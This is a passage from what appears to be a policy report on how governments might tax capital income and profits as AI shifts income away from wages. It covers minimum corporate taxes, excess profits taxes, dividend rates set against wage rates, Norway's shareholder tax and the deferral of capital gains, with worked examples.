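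Suppose a group earns a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, and has a payroll of 200 and buildings and equipment worth 200 there. The rules exempt profit equal to a percentage of payroll and physical assets, and that percentage will fall to 5 for both by 2033. At that rate, 20 of the profit is exempt and the other 80 bears an additional tax of 10 percent, or 8. The country where the group recorded the profit can collect this top-up first. If it does not, the parent company's country can, followed by other countries where the group operates. A group that replaced its local staff with software would lose the payroll exemption and pay more.

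The largest gap concerns American groups. Under an arrangement countries agreed in January 2026, the second and third steps of Pillar Two no longer apply to groups with an American parent, which face a separate US minimum tax on foreign profits. Other countries can still charge a domestic top-up on the profits that American groups record there, so Windfall Trust overstates the exemption when it describes Pillar Two as going ahead without applying to them. But those countries cannot use Pillar Two to tax profits that an American AI company records at home or in a third country.

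Revenue from the top-up tax goes mainly to places where companies record their profits. Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. Speck asks whether governments will now compete for multinationals through tax incentives. For instance, a country could collect the top-up and return some of it as grants or refundable credits.

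Compliance is also a problem. By October 2026, Indonesia's tax authority had identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to fall under the minimum tax, but only 25 percent of them had met its requirements, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

Windfall Trust cites an OECD estimate that the 15 percent minimum tax would raise an additional $155 billion to $190 billion a year worldwide. The estimate predates the exemption for American groups, so it is now probably too high. The tax appears to do little economic harm. *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Speck 2026) describes a July 2026 paper that models how multinationals spread the effects of tax changes across countries. In that model, a minimum tax outside the United States reduces investment in intangible assets, such as software and patents, by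 0.2 to 0.4 percent in the regions that adopt it, and reduces output there by about a sixth as much.

The minimum tax weakens the mobility argument but doesn't eliminate it. A company that moved $100 of profit from a country with a 25 percent rate to one with no corporate tax used to save $25. With a 15 percent floor it saves about $10, which is still enough to justify some legal fees.

### Shareholders whom a personal tax does not reach

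The main limit on the IMF's advice is that a country can charge its personal tax only to taxable residents. If they own a fraction s of the company's shares, the formula becomes:

tax collected as a share of profit = c + (1 − c) × d × s

When s is a quarter, the 20 percent dividend tax raises 3.75 instead of 15. The corporate tax still raises 25 because the company owes it regardless of who owns the shares.

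Suppose the government wants to collect another 3 from the same 100 of profit. If taxable residents own all the shares, it can raise the dividend tax from 20 to 24 percent. If they own a quarter, it would have to raise the dividend tax to 36 percent or the corporate rate from 25 to just over 28 percent.

Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020) that taxable accounts held about 25 percent of US corporate stock in 2019, down from about 80 percent in 1965. Foreigners held about 40 percent in 2019, retirement accounts held about 30 percent, and nonprofits held most of the rest. Rosenthal and Livia Mucciolo found a similar taxable share for 2022 in a 2024 update.

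In Britain the share is lower. The Office for National Statistics found that at the end of 2022 foreigners owned 57.7 percent of the shares in listed British companies and British individuals owned 10.8 percent. The individuals held some of their shares in tax-free savings accounts.

The limit is less severe than these percentages suggest, for three reasons. First, the percentages describe ownership of corporate stock, most of it in large companies. The bicycle-repair firm's sole owner is a taxable resident, so a personal tax works well if much of the gain from AI goes to small local businesses.

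Second, pension income is often taxable when people retire. Where savers deduct their contributions and pay tax on their pensions, the effect is similar to deducting investment immediately. The government still gets a share of any rent, though it may have to wait 30 years for it.

Third, many countries withhold tax on dividends their companies pay to foreigners. Tax treaties commonly cap the rate at 15 percent, or 5 percent when the recipient is a company with a large stake. If foreigners own 40 percent of the shares, withholding 15 percent would raise 4.50 from the original 100 of profit, more than residents pay. But a government that raises its residents' tax rate collects no more from foreigners unless it renegotiates its treaties.

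Ownership of the leading AI companies is only partly public. After its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation is a charity and owes no personal tax. Microsoft's shareholders, who indirectly own its stake, include many pension funds and foreigners. OpenAI's other investors include SoftBank of Japan.

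Anthropic's investors include Amazon, Alphabet and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Among founders of listed companies, Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13 percent of Meta in 2025 and Jensen Huang owned between 3 and 4 percent of Nvidia. The personal tax the IMF recommends works best on founders like these, provided it covers capital gains. These details aren't enough to estimate the AI industry's taxable share reliably. A ministry that needs an estimate should ask its tax authority to match residents' returns to company share registers, and should treat a quarter as a rough assumption for the United States only.

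### Taxing excess profits

An excess profits tax is an extra tax on company profits above a benchmark. IMF staff suggested in 2024 that governments consider one. It would reach foreign and tax-exempt shareholders because the company pays it.

The benchmark can be based on past profits. In 2022, the European Union required its members to impose a charge of at least 33 percent, or an equivalent measure, on oil, gas, coal and refining companies. The charge applied to profits more than 20 percent above a company's recent average. At the minimum rate, a company that averaged 100 and then earned 200 would pay 33 percent of 80, or 26.40. This method suits a sudden rise in energy prices but works poorly for AI. A start-up that lost money in the years used for the comparison has an average of zero or less, so all of its first profits would count as excess.

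The other benchmark is a normal return on the company's capital. If the normal return is 10 percent, a company that earns 300 on capital of 1,000 has an excess profit of 200, and a 20 percent surcharge on that raises 40. The problem with this benchmark is that capital is hard to measure. Accountants usually treat research and the training of AI models largely as running costs, so much of an AI company's investment never appears on its balance sheet. If the company in the example had invested another 1,000 in research that was left off its balance sheet, its normal return would be 200 and its true excess profit 100, so the surcharge of 40 would take 40 percent of the excess.

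Windfall Trust proposes a progressive corporate tax, which would charge the companies with the largest profits a higher rate worldwide. For example, OpenAI might pay more than 30 percent if it earned $100 billion, while a small business paid the usual 20 percent. The trust suggests gradually raising the global minimum tax for this purpose and roughly estimates that a 25 percent minimum would bring in at least $400 billion a year. It acknowledges that large companies would try to split themselves into smaller ones and that governments would find it very hard to agree.

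The tax base is also a problem. The trust presents its proposal as a way to tax economic rents, but a large profit isn't necessarily an excessive one. A company that earned $100 billion on $2 trillion of capital would pay the top rate despite a return of only 5 percent, while a small firm with a local monopoly would pay the ordinary rate. A surcharge on returns above a generous benchmark would target rents better, if the tax authority adds past research spending to the company's capital.

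### Three countries compared

The value of the IMF's advice depends on where the profits from AI arise and who owns them. In the invented example below, AI reduces wages by 100 in each of three countries. Employers keep part of the savings as profit and pay the rest in fees to AI companies. For simplicity, AI costs nothing to run and companies pay out all their profits as dividends. The corporate tax is 25 percent everywhere, and the dividend tax is 20 percent.

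| | Country that hosts AI companies | Rich country that imports AI | Low-income country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit in the country | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Fees to foreign AI companies | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Taxable residents' stake in the country's companies | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Corporate tax | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Personal tax on dividends | 3.75 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Gain from adding 10 points to the dividend tax | 1.88 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
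| Gain from adding 5 points to the corporate tax | 4.75 | 2.94 | 1.98 |

The last two rows leave out any change in companies' behavior. Such changes would reduce the gain from the corporate tax more than the gain from the dividend tax. The rich importer's personal tax includes 0.60 from shares in foreign AI companies. That figure assumes that the country accounts for 2 percent of those companies' sales and that its taxable residents own 0.2 percent of the shares. Residents then receive dividends equal to a tenth of what the companies earn from the country after foreign tax.

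The United States, the clearest example of a host country, can also tax some of the profit that its companies earn from foreign customers. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. A higher personal tax would reach founders and other wealthy residents, but most of the new profit belongs to owners who would not pay it.

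The country that hosts AI companies has the best case for taxing companies, including through an excess profits tax. Its AI companies can move ownership of software abroad, but moving engineers, data centers and investors is much harder. Clausing's *The future of US international corporate tax reform* proposes strengthening American corporate taxation and aligning it more closely with international action. But retirement accounts would bear part of a higher corporate tax, and AI companies that still make losses would pay little or nothing under either a higher corporate tax or an excess profits tax.

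A rich country that imports AI can tax the businesses that use it, but its corporate tax base depends on what AI companies charge. If a dominant foreign supplier raised its fees from 40 to 80, local businesses' profit would fall from 60 to 20 and their corporate tax from 15 to 5. Revenue from the personal tax on residents' foreign shares would rise by only 0.60. That revenue would offset more of the loss if residents owned more of the AI companies.

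Pillar One, the other half of the OECD plan, would let such a country tax part of the foreign company's profit. Under its main rule, the countries where the largest companies have customers would share the right to tax a quarter of those companies' profits above 10 percent of revenue. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $30 billion. The excess is $20 billion, and customers' countries could tax $5 billion of it. A country with 2 percent of the sales could tax $100 million of the $600 million the company earned there, which would raise $25 million at a 25 percent rate.

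Even that modest amount is not available yet. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) said in January that the Pillar One negotiations were at an impasse. Participating governments have asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

The importer can instead tax services where customers use them. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), argues that broad taxes of this kind work better than narrower alternatives such as some taxes on gross revenue. It also advises governments to assess these taxes together, since one can change the effects of another. VAT is one of the broad taxes. Businesses can normally reclaim it on an AI subscription, so the revenue comes from what households buy, and the foreign company's profit remains untaxed. A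 rich importer should therefore treat the IMF's advice to tax personal capital income more heavily as part of a plan that also includes VAT and corporate tax on local businesses.

The advice is least useful to a low-income country. In the example, local people own no shares in foreign AI companies, and adding 10 points to the dividend tax raises 0.15. The outcome could be worse in a country where many people work in call centers for foreign clients. If the clients switch to AI, the country loses the wages, and no local business earns a profit to replace them.

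Such countries also have more reason to protect their corporate tax. The IMF's *Fixing International Corporate Taxation* (2014) reports that developing countries raise a larger share of their revenue from corporate tax than advanced ones do. In some, a handful of foreign companies supplied 10 to 15 percent of all tax revenue, so one company's decision to move its profits could noticeably reduce the government's income. These figures are old, but they show why it would be risky for such countries to cut corporate tax in exchange for higher personal taxes. A domestic top-up tax is a safer first step, because a low-income country that taxes large foreign groups at less than 15 percent may otherwise leave the difference for another government to collect.

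A withholding tax on payments for foreign AI services could raise more than a tax on shareholders. At 10 percent, it would raise 6 from the 60 in fees, 20 times what the existing dividend tax raises. The supplier might add the tax to its price, leaving local customers to pay it. Many treaties also forbid such a tax when the supplier has no office or staff in the country. International Tax Review notes that developing countries gave up taxing rights in many treaties, with limited evidence that they gained investment in return. Some governments in talks on a United Nations tax convention support requiring countries to renegotiate treaties that conflict with the convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. A low-income country should check which suppliers its current treaties allow it to tax before counting on this revenue.

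## Setting the rate on capital income against the rate on wages

Governments that raise taxes on shareholders also have to consider the tax on wages, because business owners can choose to pay themselves in dividends or salaries. Owners will take dividends if these are taxed much less than salaries, which will shrink wage tax revenue for reasons unrelated to AI, and they will switch to salaries if dividends are taxed more.

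Governments can tax wages and capital income in two main ways. A comprehensive income tax adds up a person's wages, interest, dividends and other income and applies one progressive schedule to the total. A dual income tax applies progressive rates to wages and a flat, usually lower rate to capital income. Sweden, Norway and Finland introduced dual income taxes between 1991 and 1993, according to *Taxing dividends in a dual income tax system* (Selin 2024). Many countries mix the two designs. The United States, for example, taxes interest like wages but most dividends at lower rates.

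### One schedule or two

Under a comprehensive tax, an investor and a nurse with the same income pay the same tax, and neither gains by relabeling wages as capital income or the reverse. Selin explains that standard theory also recommends equal rates on efficiency grounds if people would relabel a lot of income when the rates differ, even if capital responds more strongly to tax than work does. With unequal rates, people spend money on tax planning, and the higher rate on wages raises little extra revenue.

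The usual argument for a dual tax is that saving and investment respond more to tax than work does. Nordic studies mostly find that reported earnings rise by about 2 percent when workers' take-home share of extra pay rises by 10 percent. The response of capital is harder to measure, though Danish evidence suggests it is larger. A flat rate also limits the damage from taxing interest that only compensates savers for inflation.

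Flat rates are also easier to enforce. Bastani and Waldenström point out that progressive taxes on capital income are vulnerable because tax authorities struggle to verify who the saver is. A lawyer with a 50 percent tax rate and 10,000 in interest could save 4,000 by moving the deposit to a student son whose rate is 10 percent. With a flat rate, the move would save nothing, and the bank could deduct the right tax without knowing anything else about its customer.

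A country with a comprehensive tax could follow the IMF's advice by abolishing special low rates, and a country with a dual tax could do so by raising the flat rate or taxing large dividends more heavily.

### What countries charge now

The table compares top rates on wages and dividends. The dividend figures come from the Tax Foundation's *Dividend Tax Rates in Europe* and *Integrated Tax Rates on Corporate Income in Europe*, which rely mainly on OECD data. The European wage rates come from the Tax Foundation's *Top Personal Income Tax Rates in Europe*, and the US rate comes from the Tax Policy Center's *OECD Countries*. The wage and dividend rates are for 2025 or 2026 where available, and the corporate rates are for 2024.

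| Country | Personal tax on wages | Personal tax on dividends | Dividends, including corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 54.0% | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Sweden (listed shares) | 52.3% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| United Kingdom | 45.0% | 39.4% | 54.5% |
| United States | 43.7% | 28.7% | 47.0% |
| Switzerland | 39.7% | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Poland | 36.0% | 19.0% | 34.4% |

Dividends look lightly taxed in all six countries if the corporate tax is left out. When it is included, Britain and the United States tax dividends more heavily than wages. But the wage column omits social security contributions and payroll taxes, which can be large. Selin calculates that they bring the total tax on top wages in Sweden to 66 percent.

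The OECD (2023) made a fuller comparison, using 2021 rules, for people earning five times the average wage. In almost every member country, individuals paid a lower tax rate on dividends than on wages. The gap was generally smaller after adding the taxes that companies pay, and it reversed in some countries, including Switzerland and Colombia. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of dividends because it counts social security contributions as a tax, although they can give people pension rights.

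Several governments have recently moved toward the IMF's advice, according to the OECD's latest survey of tax reforms. Britain raised its two lower dividend rates by 2 percentage points, to 10.75 and 35.75 percent, and will tax savings income at up to 47 percent from April 2027. France raised its social levy on capital income from 9.2 to 10.6 percent. Brazil introduced a minimum tax of up to 10 percent on high incomes, partly to discourage income shifting. South Korea instead introduced lower rates, until 2028, on dividends from listed companies that pay out much of their profits.

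### The owner-manager's choice

Suppose a consultant owns a company that has 200 left after all costs except the consultant's own pay. The top tax rate on wages is 50 percent and the corporate rate is 22 percent. The consultant can take the 200 as wages, which the company deducts from its profit, or leave it as profit and take what remains after corporate tax as a dividend.

| | Wages | Dividend taxed at 20% | Dividend taxed at 35.9% |
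|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax | 0 | 44.00 | 44.00 |
| Personal tax | 100.00 | 31.20 | 56.00 |
| Left for the owner | 100.00 | 124.80 | 100.00 |

With a 20 percent dividend tax, the consultant gains 24.80 by calling pay for the same work a dividend, a practice known as income shifting. Ordinary employees have little chance to do this because their employers report their wages to the tax authority.

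The dividend rate that removes the gain is:

(top wage rate − corporate rate) / (1 − corporate rate)

With wages taxed at 50 percent and corporate profits at 22 percent, the dividend rate needed to prevent shifting is (50 − 22) / (100 − 22), or 35.9 percent. Because the three rates are linked, a government can't change one in isolation. Taxand reports that Finland plans to cut its corporate rate from 20 to 18 percent in 2027. With wages taxed at 56 percent, the cut would raise the required dividend rate from 45 to 46.3 percent.

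The wage rate in the formula should include payroll tax, which an owner-manager also avoids by taking dividends. A British company pays 15 percent on top of the salary, and a top earner pays 45 percent income tax and 2 percent national insurance. Together these take 53.9 percent of what the salary costs the company. With a 25 percent corporate rate, a dividend tax of 38.5 percent would remove the gain from taking dividends, slightly less than the 39.35 percent Britain charges. But companies with small profits pay only 19 percent corporate tax, so removing the gain would require a dividend tax of 43.1 percent, and their top-earning owners still do better with dividends.

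A single dividend rate can't equalize the tax on wages and dividends for every owner. For someone with a 30 percent tax rate on wages, the matching dividend rate is only 10.3 percent. At a dividend rate of 35.9 percent, that owner keeps 140 of the 200 by taking wages but 100 by taking a dividend, and so has a reason to report even a genuine return on capital as pay. Lower dividend rates for people with modest incomes reduce this problem.

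### Norway's shareholder tax

Norway exempts the normal return but taxes anything above it at a high rate. If an investor pays 1,000,000 kroner for shares and the risk-free interest rate is 3 percent, the investor has a tax-free allowance of 30,000 kroner a year. The company still pays 22 percent tax on its profit.

If the first year's dividend is 20,000, the investor owes no personal tax and carries the unused 10,000 forward with interest. The second year's allowance is 30,000 plus 10,300, or 40,300. If the company then pays a dividend of 100,000, the investor owes 37.84 percent of the remaining 59,700, or about 22,600. An investor who sells pays the same rate on any gain above the unused allowance and can deduct a loss at that rate.

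The combined tax on profits above the allowance is 51.5 percent. Top wages are taxed at between 49.5 and 55.8 percent, depending on the employer's payroll tax, so there is little to gain from taking wages as profits. A consultant whose company has the legal minimum capital of 30,000 kroner can take only 900 kroner a year within the allowance.

The allowance includes no extra return for risk. Peter Birch Sørensen's *Neutral Taxation of Shareholder Income* (2005) concludes that the tax does not distort investment and financing decisions if investors can deduct their losses in full. The government then shares losses as well as gains, so the allowance does not need to compensate investors for risk. In practice, Norway's rules only partly meet this condition on losses, because investors who sell at a loss cannot use leftover allowances to increase the loss they deduct.

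### Before and after the 2006 reform

Norway adopted this tax because its previous rules had failed. From 1992, shareholders paid no further personal tax on most dividends. To stop owner-managers from exploiting this, the government treated a normal return on their company's assets as capital income and taxed most of the remaining profit as labor income, whether or not the company paid it out. This split applied to owners who worked more than 300 hours a year in the business, unless passive owners held at least two-thirds of the shares.

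Owners responded by bringing in passive shareholders, who for a time could include their adult children. Selin reports that the share of companies covered by the rules fell from 55 percent in 1992 to 32 percent in 2000. The incentive to escape the rules also grew as the gap between the top tax rates on labor and capital widened from 28.1 percentage points in 1992 to 36.7 points in 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The 2006 Tax Reform* (2011).

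Norway's 2006 reform raised the top personal rate on dividends from zero to 28 percent and applied the tax to all individual shareholders, so it no longer mattered who worked in the company. It also cut the top rates on wages. The government later cut the corporate rate and raised the dividend rate, which kept the combined rate close to the rate on wages.

The government announced the tax in advance, and owners took their money out early. Annette Alstadsæter and Erik Fjærli found in *Neutral Taxation of Shareholder Income?* (2009) that dividends from unlisted companies surged before 2006 and dropped sharply afterward. The early payouts appear to have reduced the companies' equity and raised their debt relative to it. A ministry planning a similar tax should therefore expect unusually low dividends in the tax's first years and should not treat the shortfall as permanent.

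The Norwegian Ministry of Finance concluded in 2011 that the reform had solved the income-shifting problem. It also cited an estimate that the tax system's redistributive effect rose by 11 percent between 2005 and 2008. But the ministry was judging its own tax, and 2005 is a poor starting point because wealthy owners received unusually large, lightly taxed dividends that year. The evidence on shifting is stronger, since the reform removed most of the reward for it, though owners can still postpone the tax by leaving profits in a holding company.

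Norway closed the gap partly by cutting wage taxes by 12 billion kroner, or about 0.8 percent of GDP excluding oil and gas. Statistics Norway estimated that 23 percent of this revenue would return over time as people worked more. A government trying to replace lost wage tax would have to close more of the gap by raising the tax on dividends.

### Sweden and Finland

Sweden and Finland tax dividends lightly up to an allowance and more like wages above it. They differ mainly in how they calculate the allowance. The rates below are Selin's for 2024 and include corporate tax on dividends and payroll tax on wages.

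| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Unlisted, with few owners who work there | All unlisted companies |
| Main basis of the allowance | A fixed amount or the wage bill | 8% of net assets |
| Tax on dividends within the allowance | 36.5% | 26 to 27%; 43% above €150,000 |
| Tax on dividends above the allowance | 65% | 54% |
| Tax on top wages | 66% | 56% |

Sweden's simplified rules for closely held companies took effect in January 2026. According to CMS's *New rules on closely held companies*, the allowance now starts with a basic amount of 322,400 kronor, regardless of how much the owner has invested. In 2024 the fixed amount was 204,300 kronor, and a company could be founded with 25,000. At the 2024 rates, a top earner who takes 322,400 kronor as a dividend instead of wages saves about 120,000 kronor in tax without needing any capital to justify the saving.

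The allowance also includes a portion based on wages. According to PwC, owners no longer have to pay themselves a minimum salary to qualify for it, and a deduction from the wage bill applies instead. Each 100 kronor of wages above that deduction adds 50 kronor to the allowance. This discourages automation, because an owner who uses AI to cut the wage bill by 2.5 million kronor can lose 1.25 million of the allowance. The personal tax on that amount of dividends rises from 20 to 55 percent, which costs the owner 437,500 kronor, or 17.5 percent of the wages saved. This applies only to owners who use the whole allowance. Sweden also caps the amount it taxes as labor income, so the high rate does not apply to payouts above the cap.

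Finland's allowance is harder to obtain without capital. It is 8 percent of the company's net assets, so a consultant whose company has net assets of €50,000 can take €4,000 at the low rate. But an owner can increase the allowance by leaving profits in the company, even if the money is only held in financial investments. The 8 percent return is also well above what a safe investment usually pays, so owners can take some economic rent and some pay for their work at the low rate.

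The best measurement of income shifting comes from Finland, which in 2005 began to tax dividends of more than €90,000 a year from unlisted companies. Jarkko Harju and Tuomas Matikka found that two-thirds of the owners' response was relabeling income between wages and dividends, and one-third was a change in real activity. For Sweden, Alstadsæter and Jacob found that owner-managers shifted income from wages to dividends after the 2006 dividend tax cut. If dividends fall after a tax increase, a ministry should therefore check whether the owners' wages have risen before concluding that the tax has hurt the economy.

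Some countries instead set a minimum salary for the owner and tax the rest of the owner's income from the company as capital income. In 2022 the Netherlands required the highest of three amounts: 75 percent of the pay in a comparable job, the wage of the company's best-paid employee, or €48,000. This works poorly if AI makes some owners far more productive than the employees they are compared with. A consultant who earns 400,000 with the help of AI, in a field where employees earn 80,000, could take most of the income as dividends.

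A lenient rule may still have some merit. Selin and the economist Laurent Simula showed in 2020 that the best policy can allow some income shifting if the people who shift most easily would also work much more if their tax rate were lower. There is little evidence on whether owners respond that strongly, so this result is a weak basis for a permanent gap of 30 percentage points.

### How much business profit is pay for work

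Income shifting matters more if most of private companies' profit comes from their owners' labor. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick tested whether it does in the United States in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019). They used tax records to link owners to 11 million pass-through firms, whose profits go directly on the owners' tax returns. When an owner retired or died prematurely, the firm's profit fell by about three-quarters. They therefore classified three-quarters of pass-through profit as a return to the owners' human capital, and concluded that most top earners live mainly from their work and skills.

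This challenged the approach of Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who counted the profits of S corporations, a common type of pass-through, as capital income. They concluded in 2018 that capital drove most of the rise in top American incomes after the late 1990s.

The three-quarters figure has two weaknesses. A sudden death can disrupt a healthy business, so some of the lost profit may have come from the firm itself. The definition of human capital is also broad, covering everything that leaves with the owner, including contacts and reputation. Suppose a surgeon's clinic makes a profit of 1,000,000, which drops to 250,000 when the surgeon retires. If another surgeon would do the same work for 400,000, only that amount is labor income in the usual sense, and the other 350,000 of lost profit is closer to economic rent.

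Whether this income is pay for work or rent, there is no strong case for taxing it at a lower rate than wages. In a 2022 paper, the same four economists also attributed about a third of the decline in the US corporate labor share since 1978 to owners who take their pay as profit. A ministry that ignored this could blame AI for a fall in the labor share that its own tax rates had caused.

### Founders and staff paid in shares

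AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which makes labor and capital income even harder to separate. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors.

Suppose a founder buys shares in a new AI company for 100, works for four years on a low salary and sells the shares for 10 million. Part of the gain is pay for that work, and almost all the rest reflects an unusually good idea, market power or luck. Almost none of it is a return on the 100 invested. Most tax systems treat all of it as a capital gain.

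An engineer who joins later receives shares worth 400,000 and owes wage tax on that amount when the shares become hers. If the shares triple in value before she sells them, the additional 800,000 is a capital gain. She and the founder may have done similar work, but she pays the wage rate on a third of her 1.2 million, while the founder pays it on none of the 10 million.

American law widens this difference. Founders can elect to pay income tax on their shares when they receive them, while the shares are worth almost nothing. The top federal rate on the later gain is 23.8 percent, compared with 37 percent for wages. If the company was small enough when it issued the shares, and the founder holds them for five years, up to $15 million of the gain may be free of federal tax.

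Taxing founders' gains as wages would require someone to estimate what their work was worth. Norway's tax doesn't require that estimate. A founder who invested 100 has a tiny allowance and pays 37.84 percent on nearly the whole gain when selling. Together with the corporate tax on the company's profits, this roughly matches the tax on a top salary. The match depends on the company eventually paying that corporate tax, so the founder's total is lower if the company moves its profits to a low-tax country.

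Several governments are instead making share-based pay more attractive. Taxand reports that Finland planned to improve the tax treatment of stock options in growth companies by 2026, and the OECD notes that Britain raised the limits of its tax-favored share option scheme. Luxembourg taxes some of the performance pay of investment fund managers at a quarter of their normal rate. These concessions may help companies recruit, but they also move pay out of the wage tax base that the IMF's advice is meant to protect.

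### What higher rates would do to saving, start-ups and risk-taking

Opponents argue that a higher tax on capital income reduces saving, but the effect seems to depend on how wealthy the saver is. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (2020) that cutting Denmark's former wealth tax led the very rich to accumulate considerably more. Marius Ring found that less wealthy Norwegians saved slightly more when they owed more wealth tax, apparently to offset it. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2014 that each dollar Denmark spent on tax breaks for pensions raised total saving by only about one cent, because people mostly moved money from other accounts. A moderate tax increase is therefore unlikely to change ordinary households' saving much, but it would probably slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

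The objection about entrepreneurship was prominent in Sweden, where business owners complained in the 1990s that the allowance depended on how much they had invested and not on their success. Norway's allowance also depends on the amount invested. Taxing a successful founder heavily does not by itself favor a salaried job over a start-up if the total tax on the two is the same, but it can reduce the money available to the start-up. Alexander Edwards and Maximilian Todtenhaupt found in 2020 that a US exemption for gains on shares in small companies raised the amount invested in start-ups by about 12 percent. Because they studied investors who put in money, their finding supports exempting a normal return on new shares more than it supports exempting the whole gain of a founder who invested almost nothing.

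The effect on risk-taking depends mainly on how the government treats losses. Suppose an investment of 100 has an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, for an average gain of 10. If gains are taxed at 36 percent and losses are deductible at the same rate, the investor gains 38.40 or loses 25.60. The average gain falls to 6.40, but the possible loss shrinks in proportion, so the investor can invest more without taking on more risk than before the tax. If losses are not deductible, the investor still gains 38.40 but loses the full 40, for an average loss of 0.80.

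Dominika Langenmayr and Rebecca Lester found in *Taxation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2018) that higher tax rates went with more risk-taking among companies that expected to use their losses, and with slightly less among those that did not. Individual investors often face strict limits on deducting losses. Americans, for instance, can deduct only $3,000 of net capital losses a year from their other income and must carry the rest forward. A government that raises its rate on dividends and gains toward Norway's 38 percent should therefore relax such limits at the same time.

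## Taxing gains that have not been sold and profits that have not been paid out

A tax on dividends and interest applies only when a company pays its investors. Much of the gain from AI arrives earlier, because investors bid up share prices as soon as they expect higher profits. Fast-growing companies also pay out little of what they earn. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the chip maker Nvidia earned $72.9 billion and paid $0.8 billion in dividends, so a personal tax on dividends alone would have applied to about 1 percent of its profit. Nvidia also spent $33.7 billion buying back its own shares, which supports the value of the remaining shares without giving shareholders who keep theirs any taxable income.

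Most rich countries tax capital gains, but usually only when the owner sells. Owners can therefore choose when to pay the tax, and can sometimes avoid it entirely.

### What delay is worth

Suppose an investor puts 100 into shares that pay no dividend and grow 10 percent a year, and the tax rate on gains is 25 percent. If the government taxes the gain every year, the investor keeps 7.5 percent a year and has 425 after 20 years. If it waits until the investor sells after 20 years, the shares grow to 673, the investor pays a quarter of the 573 gain in tax, and 530 is left. A yearly tax of about 13 percent would have left the same amount, so the delay cuts the effective tax rate almost in half.

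| Years held | Left if taxed yearly | Left if taxed at sale | Effective yearly rate when taxed at sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.5 | 107.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 144 | 146 | 22% |
| 20 | 425 | 530 | 13% |
| 40 | 1,804 | 3,419 | 8% |

To leave the investor with 425 after 20 years, a tax at sale would need a rate of 43 percent.

In the example, the government collects 143 if it waits for the sale but only 108 if it taxes the gains every year, because the money it leaves with the investor keeps growing. For a government that borrows at 3 percent, the two are worth about the same today (79 and 75), provided the shares rise as expected. The main problems with waiting are that the government gets no revenue for 20 years and that the investor may never sell.

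In the United States, heirs can treat inherited shares as if they had bought them at their market value on the day the owner died. If the investor dies holding the shares, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain of 573, so the effective rate is zero. The estate tax may still apply, but in 2026 it exempts the first $15 million per person.

### How owners put off the tax

The simplest way to defer tax on a gain is to keep the shares and live on other income. An owner who needs cash can borrow. For example, a founder whose shares cost almost nothing and who wants to spend 1 million would have to sell 1.33 million in shares if gains were taxed at 25 percent. Borrowing 1 million at 5 percent would instead cost 50,000 a year, and the founder would keep those shares, which would gain 133,000 in a year if they rose 10 percent. If the country forgives the tax on unsold gains when the owner dies, the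 heirs can sell shares tax-free and repay the loan.

Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow found in *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing in the Taxation of the Rich* (2024) that the richest Americans borrow little compared with their unrealized gains, although borrowing attracts most of the publicity. Most of them do not need to spend the money. A tax on loans secured by shares would therefore leave most of those gains untaxed.

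Owners of private companies can also keep profits in a holding company, a company whose main purpose is to own shares in others. In France, 95 percent of a dividend from a subsidiary to its parent company is generally exempt from corporate tax. If a business pays 1 million euros to its owner's holding company, the tax is 12,500, which leaves 987,500 to invest. If it paid the owner directly, the 30 percent flat tax that France introduced in 2018 would leave 700,000.

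Leaving undistributed profits out of personal income tax has a large effect on the richest households. Economists Laurent Bach, Antoine Bozio, Arthur Guillouzouic and Clément Malgouyres calculated in 2023 that taxes took 46 percent of the income of French households at the threshold of the richest 0.1 percent, but only 26 percent for the richest 75 or so. Their measure of income included the profits of companies the households controlled, much of which stayed in holding companies.

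Governments have partial remedies. The United States charges an extra 20 percent on passive income that some closely held companies do not distribute. The Netherlands treats a company's loans to its owner as a dividend once they pass €500,000. But a general charge on retained profits would also hit businesses saving for a new factory. In *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag*, a June letter to the Dutch Senate, Eerenberg (2026) agreed with the country's economic forecasting agency that business assets and investments inside a company are hard to separate in practice.

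### French dividends in 2013 and 2018

France's dividend tax increase in 2013 and cut in 2018 show how readily owners change the timing of payouts. Until 2013, shareholders could choose a flat income tax rate of 21 percent on dividends, plus social levies. The government then taxed dividends on the same progressive schedule as wages, with a top rate of 45 percent but a partial exemption. In 2018 it replaced this with a flat rate of 30 percent, including social levies.

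French household dividends fell sharply in 2013. They rose from about €14 billion in 2017 to more than €23 billion in 2018, according to the committee that evaluates the reform for the government. In *Follow the Money!* (2019), Bach and colleagues used household and company tax records to show that dividends responded very strongly to both tax changes, and that owners who controlled their companies adjusted dividends immediately.

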